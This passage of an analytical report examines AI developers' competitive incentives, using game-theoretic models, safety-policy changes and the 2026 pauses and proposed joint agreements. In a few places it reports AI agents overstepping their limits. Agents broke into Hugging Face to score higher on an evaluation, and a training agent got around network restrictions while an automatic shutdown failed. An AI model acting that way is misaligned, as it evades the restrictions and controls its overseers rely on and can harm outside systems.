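With no detection lag, cheating is worth 0.345. Its value rises to 0.400, the value of pacing, at a lag of L* = 0.61. A developer that cheats undetected for that long gains a lead that keeps its profits 36 percent higher than if the two had stayed level. The longest lag at which pacing can hold is only 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.6. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at every lag.

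These times are in the model's units, not months. But if every rate in the example doubled, including the discount rate, L* would halve. A delay that did little harm when progress was slow could undo cooperation once AI began to speed up its own development.

Holding a model back for safety testing lengthens the delay before rivals learn of a developer's progress, unless they can find out what it is holding back. While Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model, for example, it had a stronger model than the public could see. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a developer could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator. This is an independent assessor who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee.

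In this version of the model, a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until its release. Real systems can do harm before then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Danger before release would make secret racing less attractive, because the risk would come sooner but the profit would not. But a developer can also use an unreleased system to build the next one, which makes secrecy more valuable.

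### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues set out five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. Let a be its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects and d if both defect. It should cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Self-interest can be enough to make a developer slow down when it trusts the others to do the same (high p), gains a lot if they all slow down (high a), loses little if it slows down alone (high b), gains little by racing ahead while the others slow down (low c), and would do badly, along with the others, if nobody slowed down (low d).

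Fudenberg and Koh's model can supply the four payoffs. Take a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.3, and let each firm choose between racing from the start and pacing until it sees the other race:

| Payoffs to A, B | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.284, 0.382 |
| A races | 0.382, 0.284 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a stag hunt. A does best to pace only if it is more than 77 percent sure that B will pace. With a lag of 0.1, 42 percent would be enough. As the lag approaches 0.61, A has to be almost certain, and beyond that A does better not to pace even if it is certain that B will. Slow detection thus harms cooperation by increasing both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated.

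The other conditions reduce the trust required, some more than others. Raising the payoff from joint pacing by 0.02, or lowering the payoff from cheating by the same amount, reduces it from 77 to 61 percent. Raising a lone pacer's payoff by 0.02, or lowering the payoff from joint racing by as much, reduces it only to 69 percent. In this example, rewarding joint restraint or penalizing cheating helps more than compensating the victims of cheating.

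Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close rivals, because a small gain in speed can change who is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium gives a reason why it could instead be harder when one developer is far ahead. The leader waits at the threshold while its rival, still safely below it, catches up, so the leader gives up its lead for joint safety. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader refuses to wait and races for good once its profits are more than about 2.4 times its rival's. A large lead may therefore reduce the need to hurry while also giving the leader more to lose by waiting.

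Some developers have said they would slow down if their competitors did. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

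Such statements fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as they fit the stag hunt, since players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A promise to pace isn't strong evidence either. In the table, a firm that secretly means to race earns 0.382 if its rival believes the promise and 0.345 if it doesn't, so the firm has a reason to promise anyway. A step that requires a sacrifice or can be verified is stronger evidence. Public statements can still help developers that already mean to cooperate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' statement partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, so that each developer knows the others know this too.

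### Stopping for good

In these examples, a firm that slows down can speed up again later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the case where stopping is permanent, as it might be if a company disbanded the teams it would need to start again. In its model, the firms have no safety threshold to wait for. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm has advanced and ends when both firms stop. Both keep earning from the technology they have.

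If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, both will stop once the hazard is high enough. With the same profit formula as before and a rising hazard, this happens when the hazard reaches α, the point at which a firm left to develop alone would no longer want to continue. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will too. The argument extends to any number of firms, because the last one left would stop, and the one before it can foresee that.

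That stopping point is still later than the one the firms would choose together, which is when the hazard reaches α − β. With α = 2 and β = 1, they stop at a hazard of 2 instead of 1. A firm that stopped sooner would achieve little, because its rival would continue alone to the same point and take some of the first firm's profits in the meantime.

If news of a stop arrives late, each firm would rather stop second, because the first to stop loses ground until its rival notices and remains exposed to the danger its rival is creating. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium when the average delay is long. If the delay is short enough, and some further conditions on profits and hazard hold, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though the firms overshoot the earlier stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

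Doubt about whether the rival is rational does more damage. Suppose each firm may be irrational and never stop, whatever the danger. When a firm thinks its rival is very unlikely to be rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust that the rival is rational, stopping together immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this is limited and shrinks as trust grows.

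Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make coordination harder before it makes it easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, each firm believes there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can coordinate on stopping at the same moment, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Below 0.56 units, news arrives fast enough for a rational firm to stop first and expect a quick response. An 8 percent chance is enough in this example only because a joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much as endless racing.

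These conclusions change if the most advanced system built so far remains a source of risk even after the race ends. Stopping then only keeps the risk from growing, so a severe but constant risk gives firms no reason to stop. A higher risk can even prolong the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little future profit to protect. Warnings that catastrophe is likely whatever anyone does could therefore weaken a developer's reasons for restraint.

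### When developers disagree about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If the firms disagree about it, one firm's optimism can be enough to make both race. Suppose, in the first example, that firm A believes the hazard is 0.9 and firm B believes it is 0.4. B values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races. A would much prefer that both pace, but since B is sure to race, A does best to race too.

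If A were more worried and believed the hazard was 1.5, it would slow down while it was ahead, but only until B caught up. B would then take the lead and set the level of danger for both. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of their five conditions. A company that underestimates the risk sees more advantage in cheating, so more cautious companies trust it less and have more to fear from letting it get ahead.

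*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, shows how the believed probability of disaster can change the game itself. Two sides either pause, which gives each 0, or build a superintelligent AI. The first to succeed wins W if its AI is safe, and the other side gets a smaller payoff. If the AI is unsafe, both lose D. When the rival pauses, building is worthwhile as long as

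(1 − x)W is greater than xD,

where x is the probability of disaster. When the rival builds, it is always better to build too. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma (or, if losing isn't very bad, possibly a deadlock) when x is below W/(W + D), and a stag hunt when x is above it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1 percent.

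The post concludes that an agreement is feasible for anyone whose risk estimate is above the crossover. That is true in principle, but a side whose estimate is just above the crossover needs a great deal of trust in its rival. Let W = 1 and D = 9, and suppose losing to a safe rival is worth −1. At an 11 percent risk, a side should pause only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the other will. At 20 percent, it needs to be 44 percent sure. A side needs more trust if losing is worse, although, as the post notes, the crossover stays the same. If losing is worth −5, a side that sees a 20 percent risk needs to be 71 percent sure.

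Estimates from people in the field fall on both sides of 10 percent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis has said only that it is probably not negligible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at everything, so most put it lower. People may also weigh the outcomes differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that a leader who hopes AI will bring a vastly longer life may value winning almost as much as they fear disaster. If the hope and the fear were equally strong, the crossover would be 50 percent.

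Some of this disagreement could shrink as evidence comes in. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed public debates about AI and found that the dispute over catastrophic risk was mainly about what will happen, and much less about which outcomes are desirable. In the debate that included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, participants disagreed mainly about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. Testing may help answer the first question, but the second is harder to settle safely because the clearest evidence that people can't recover from a failure would come from such a failure happening.

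Smaller incidents can shift opinion. After the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt. But developers' estimates of the risk may not converge after an incident, because one developer may see it as proof that AI is out of control and another as a fault it has now fixed.

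### More than two developers

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms. In the stag hunt with a lag of 0.3, a firm needed to be 77 percent sure that its one rival would pace. If there are several rivals and just one of them racing does as much damage, a firm needs to be 77 percent sure that all of them will pace. If it judges each rival independently, it needs to be 88 percent sure of each one when there are two, and 94 percent sure when there are four.

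The proof that firms will stop one after another holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that they see each other's actions instantly and are certain that everyone is rational. If either assumption is weakened, the number of developers matters again. New entrants are also a problem, because if the leading developers pause while their products stay profitable, others have a level to reach and can make money by surpassing it.

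All of these developers would also have to observe one another's speed and know where the safety threshold is. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data center training an AI system's successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. Inspectors can count missiles, but no instrument yet measures how fast an AI system is improving itself. States face similar problems of trust and observation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies these problems in a model of two countries that can each race or pause.

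## What developers have done under competition

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets out the safeguards they plan to use as their models become more dangerous. All three frameworks discuss how it would affect the company if rivals took fewer precautions. These passages are direct evidence that developers think about competitors when they decide on safety, but they don't prove that any company has cut a safeguard because of competition. The companies' actions in 2026 are mixed evidence on that question.

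### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers dangers such as AI help with biological and chemical weapons. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it said that if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

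OpenAI would decide whether it had met these conditions. The condition on overall risk is easiest to meet when a rival has been very careless, because if criminals can already get what they want from the rival's model, a second poorly guarded model adds little danger. One reckless release could therefore lead several companies to loosen their rules, and each could correctly say that its own change made little difference. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

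According to Semafor, Anthropic originally promised to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

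In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," referring to the recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore gave up its unilateral pledge because of what it expected competitors to do.

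Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on where its rivals stand. The first two rows of the table apply only to "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
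| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safeguards | None, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover |

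The first row resembles the 2013 Oxford model with public capabilities, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The second describes conditional cooperation, as in a stag hunt. But Anthropic's promise depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release it. That leaves the last row, which probably matters most while the leading developers are only a few months apart.

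These commitments may soon apply. According to Tech Trenches, METR, an independent evaluator that worked inside Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, so the finding doesn't settle whether the company has reached it.

Google DeepMind (2025) called the protection of AI models against theft "a collective-action problem". In the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, the company writes that certain safeguards it adopts would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." Google DeepMind is explaining why precautions may achieve little alone, not warning that it will drop them. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes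 the framework for relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

Good security does less for a developer when its rivals' security is weak, because a thief who needs only one copy of a dangerous model will go to the developer with the weakest security. Suppose three developers have equivalent models, good security costs each of them 3, and each loses 5 if a model is stolen from any of them. If both rivals have good security, the third developer spends 3 to save 5. If either rival doesn't, the third spends 3 and saves nothing. A developer that thinks each rival is 75 percent likely to invest in good security, independently of the other, expects to save 0.75² × 5 = 2.8, which is less than 3, so it doesn't invest. At 80 percent, it expects to save 3.2, so it invests.

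A clause that depends on what rivals do describes this incentive accurately, but it may also make matters worse. If a company publishes when it might relax its safeguards, its rivals have less reason to be 80 percent sure that it will keep them. Anthropic hopes for the opposite effect, with rivals knowing that if they can demonstrate their safety, Anthropic will match them.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Many also came to expect the company to make some effort on safety but do nothing that would interfere much with its business.

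### Testing, departures and spending

There is less evidence that developers have actually cut back on safety work. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI was also automating its tests, so the amount of testing may not have fallen in proportion to the time spent. But a shorter review leaves less time to investigate the results of the automated tests.

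Companies can also test less often for reasons unrelated to rivals. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, with earlier assessments if a model had grown a great deal. It said the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

Former employees have also raised concerns about safety at AI companies. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). In September 2026, the scientist Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Business Standard reported that Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

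These people saw decisions that outsiders could not, and they gave up well-paid jobs. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and none of these remarks includes spending figures. Coxon blamed a race, while Benton's complaint, as reported, is about how much companies spend and does not give a cause.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, stayed at the company but agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, pregătit să tragă frâna dezvoltării IA*, a Romanian report based on one by Bloomberg. He thought Anthropic was doing everything it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If he is right, part of the shortfall comes from not knowing what to do, and money alone would not fix that.

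The companies' figures cover only parts of their safety spending. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. On a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83 percent (1/1.2) of the computing power for the models themselves. The overhead varies a good deal between workloads and applies only to monitored ones, so it is not comparable with the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum for safety research, which is a share of all a developer's computing power.

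Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and in November 2026 it was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Most of the first group came from teams that train and run models, so the transfers took skilled labor from capability work. Two months earlier, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 had reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. The two counts may overlap, and neither shows what share of Anthropic's staff works on safety.

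### Slowing down without an agreement

OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On August 7, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Its framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

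OpenAI then paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, Meta was speeding up at the same time. OpenAI kept a written commitment despite the cost and delays, which is hard to explain if competition always leads developers to put speed before safety.

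The delay to Astra was short, however, and the model reached the market within five weeks of the August warning. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that customers were already using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Siddiqui's article raises another possible motive for restraint. A company short of chips loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers. This cannot easily explain the August pause, which came before Astra's launch and the demand it created, but it might have reduced the loss from slowing down in September.

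The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报, but an automatic shutdown failed. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

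OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run, so it lost some of the work already done. ChatGPT and the service for outside software developers kept running. The pause therefore slowed OpenAI's progress toward later models but had little effect on its immediate revenue.

Developers that pause after an accident do so partly to fix what went wrong. OpenAI could hardly have continued with a known vulnerability in its network while American lawmakers were asking about runaway agents, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused.

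Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the company to move the start of training for its next model from November to January. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted by Tech Trenches.

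Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is finished. But the share prospectus it filed on October 26 had listed among its business risks a recent decision to delay training a new model "for more than a month". Because misleading investors carries legal risk, Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did delay something.

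In the prospectus, Anthropic said the delay was to protect the model from theft. This protection serves the public if it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it also guards Anthropic's most valuable property. A company would pay for some of it even if it didn't care about outsiders, so not all of the six-week delay is a sacrifice for safety.

The delay also did not affect current sales. Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, before its shares began trading on November 19. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

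In Gan's model, a six-week delay noticeably hurts a developer's prospects but is far from giving up the race. With three evenly matched developers and Gan's illustrative prize, arriving six weeks late would lower a developer's chance of winning by about 2.3 percentage points and its expected payoff by about 3.8 percent, before counting any gain in safety. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic made up some of the time later.

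Anthropic has added a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities, and that nobody outside the company checks whether it keeps to that distinction.

### A race to the top

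Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives it as a reason for Anthropic's existence. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

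Attracting recruits and customers through safety measures could solve part of the cost-sharing problem. If a measure costs a developer 3 and brings it a benefit of 2, but also attracts engineers worth 1.5 to the company, it becomes profitable even if no rival does the same. The argument works best for practices that recruits and customers can see. They can find out whether a company has a safety policy more easily than whether it follows the policy.

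Some safety practices have spread among developers. Anthropic adopted its first safety framework in September 2023, and by May 2024 Google DeepMind had become the third frontier developer with one. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies host embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators less access than they promised. Weaker standards can also spread by example, and thezvi asks why anyone else should commit to a pause if Anthropic can't.

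The main objection is that a safety-minded leader also speeds up the field. Amodei accepts this, writing that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it is ahead, but that being ahead accelerates everyone. thezvi replies that Anthropic's approach induces rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, which does more harm than good if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Amodei concedes that Anthropic could also set an example from second place, though he expects the effect to be weaker.

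How good the bargain is depends on how much the leader's practices reduce risk as they spread and how much the leader speeds up other developers. In Gan's model, a month's delay by all developers near full speed cuts the total hazard by about 6 percent, whether the risk of catastrophe is 75 or 25 percent. A leader that brings the whole industry forward by a month would therefore have to spread practices that cut the hazard by about 6 percent to offset the lost time. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers gain from closely following American ones suggests that a leader can move others forward by several months.

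Attempts to make AI development safer have also added competitors to the race. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 because they believed a nonprofit could be trusted with advanced AI more than a for-profit company such as Google, whose laboratory then led the field. Anthropic's founders later hoped to make the whole industry safer by building AI carefully themselves. In most models of AI races, an extra competitor raises the risk unless it makes the others more careful.

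### What competition caused

A developer without rivals could also have had the September accident. OpenAI wrongly assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet. Haste may have kept the company from catching the mistake, but engineers also make such mistakes when they aren't rushed. OpenAI's earlier decision to monitor only the work it considered riskiest is a more likely example of under-investment, since wider monitoring takes computing power that could train or run models. But a monopolist would also have wanted to save that computing power.

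Developers can have reasons other than competition to move fast. OpenAI's leaders decided years ago that it was safest to release AI widely and early, so that the public could get used to it and expose its flaws. Amodei went into AI hoping to speed up the search for treatments for disease. A company with either aim would want to move fast even without competitors, though perhaps not as fast.

Companies' explanations of their own decisions call for some caution, because competition is a convenient excuse for a decision that also saves money. Besides competition, Anthropic wrote that it changed its policy because fixed lists of safeguards had turned out to be too rigid and because it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. Both of these reasons could apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

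Developers can also cite safety to explain decisions they may have made for other reasons. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had a lot to do, including on safety and alignment. But the New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was considering waiting until 2027. The market was also volatile, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*.

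Gan and Tan disagree about how developers would respond to a warning, and the accidents of 2026 offer some evidence. OpenAI slowed down when it saw more danger, as developers do in Gan's model. Meta sped up at the same time, which is closer to Tan's prediction that the race would continue. This evidence is weak because it covers only two companies over a few months, and Meta may have thought the problem was limited to OpenAI.

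Competition's effect on safety investment is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same developer with and without rivals. Comparing companies doesn't help much, since they all face the same competition. Comparing years doesn't either, because competition, the danger of the models and safety effort all increased together. Anthropic moved more people to safety work in 2026 than it might have in a less competitive market, but its models had also become more dangerous. A developer that invests more in safety than before can still be investing less than the developers would choose if they decided together.

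The best available clue to that gap comes from comparing what a chief executive says would help if every developer did it with what his company does alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could substantially reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Anthropic's own delay in November was at least six weeks, or about a ninth of a year. Anthropic may add further delays, and Amodei may overstate the value of a slowdown that would also bind his rivals. But the models predict a gap in this direction for a developer that wants everyone to slow down and cannot count on the others to do it.

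## Agreements between developers

A developer that would slow down if its rivals did needs assurance that they will. An agreement can provide that assurance if it settles which act it limits, which developers it binds, and what a developer loses by breaking it. In 2026, the leading American developers made pledges, signed an accord at the White House and discussed a common limit on capability, but none of these efforts settled all three points.

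### What an agreement limits

Developers could agree to limit how fast they advance, how capable their models become, or what they release, or they could agree on tests that every model must pass. Leaders have a reason to prefer limits on speed, while followers have a reason to prefer limits on capability. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another. If both must wait three months before using a new model to build the next one, both lose about the same time and the gap stays roughly as it was. If both must stop at a fixed level of capability, the follower reaches that level four months after the leader, which ends the lead.

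Amodei wants a law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An agreement on testing delays developers only for as long as the tests and repairs take. An agreement on release keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but its developer can still use it internally to build a successor.

An agreement has to bind every developer that is close enough to take the lead. In Gan's model, when one of three developers holds back alone, risk falls by only about 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule. Leaving out a developer that is far behind does less harm at first, but that developer catches up while the members wait.

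The expected penalty for breaking the agreement also has to exceed the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for joint care and 5 for racing alone, the penalty must exceed 2 if inspectors catch every breach, and 4 if they catch only half. In Gan's model, a developer that breaks a common rule can raise its expected payoff from 1.59 to 2.72, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 1.13. An ordinary fine might not be enough, because that is more than the value of the developer's whole existing business, which the model sets at 1.

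### Pledges in a dilemma and in a stag hunt

A developer can pledge to be careful whatever its rivals do, or to be careful only if they are. The table shows the result of each pledge by developer A in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt from the start of the report. Developer B hears the pledge and then chooses whether to be careful, and A sees B's choice before acting. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first.

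| Commitment | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| A will be careful whatever B does, and cannot back out | B races: 0, 5 | Both are careful: 4, 4 |
| A will be careful if B is, and cannot back out | Both are careful: 3, 3 | Both are careful: 4, 4 |
| A will be careful if B is, but can back out | Both race: 1, 1 | Both are careful: 4, 4 |
| A and B agree to be careful, with an expected penalty above 2 for racing | Both are careful: 3, 3 | Both are careful: 4, 4 |

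In the stag hunt, A keeps its conditional pledge willingly, because it gets 4 if both developers are careful and only 3 if it races. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would get 5 by racing once B had committed to being careful. B can foresee this, so the pledge is useless unless something forces A to keep it.

If two developers each promise to act only after the other does, both can keep waiting and racing without breaking their promises. A common starting date would help, as would a clause under which the agreement takes effect only after every named developer has signed. The clause makes signing safe, because no developer is bound until all the others have signed. But it also lets any named developer block the agreement by refusing to sign.

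### Promises to assist and promises to follow

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to be worked out case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

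In the 2013 Oxford model with public capabilities, this promise would make the leader safer. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.3 and the third by 0.5. If the second team withdraws, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.5. If the second team also contributes its staff and computing power, the lead may grow further.

The promise is harder to apply when several developers are a few months apart, since more than one may have a good chance of success within two years. OpenAI would also have to judge that a rival was both close to success and safety-conscious, while its investors would want it to keep going. OpenAI published two essays on common limits in November 2026, and neither mentions the promise. One of them, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for competition in which "many companies can succeed", which is a different aim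 from helping one project finish.

Anthropic made its conditional pledge in June 2026, in an Anthropic Institute essay on recursive self-improvement. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic thought a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. It wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what would start and end the pause and who would decide.

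Anthropic wrote "We expect", which is a forecast rather than a commitment, and did not name the rivals that would have to join or say how much it would slow down. Tech Trenches called the statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair in that Anthropic risked little by making the pledge. The pledge could still help to build trust in a stag hunt, but it would be more useful if it named the rivals and the size of the slowdown, because those rivals could then test the offer by accepting it.

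### Calls for a joint slowdown

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatures by one count. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division.

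Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Its signatories disagreed about what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

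The statement drew such broad support partly because it asked for so little. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause on training was much more definite. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. The 2026 signatories worked at the companies, and some ran research there, so their statement is better evidence that a joint slowdown has support among developers. But they signed as individuals, and no company took on an obligation.

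Amodei made a more specific proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI could go wrong, but that current models could teach them a great deal. He was also alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development and by the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take control of computers across the internet.

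His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

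The step Anthropic took alone, letting evaluators in, does not limit speed, because a developer can do this and keep racing. Taking this step first makes sense, since an agreement on speed would need the evidence it supplies. The second step, an agreement on speed, would change the strategic situation between companies, but Amodei set no figure for it.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for the plan (Alberto, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Altman went furthest, agreeing to host evaluators and writing that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A day before Amodei's essay appeared, Fortune's editor had asked Altman why the heads of the leading companies did not meet and make a plan. He answered, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints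 at pact with other AI companies*). Altman had also told OpenAI's staff that it was unclear whether all the other developers would agree to a joint pause.

### The White House accord

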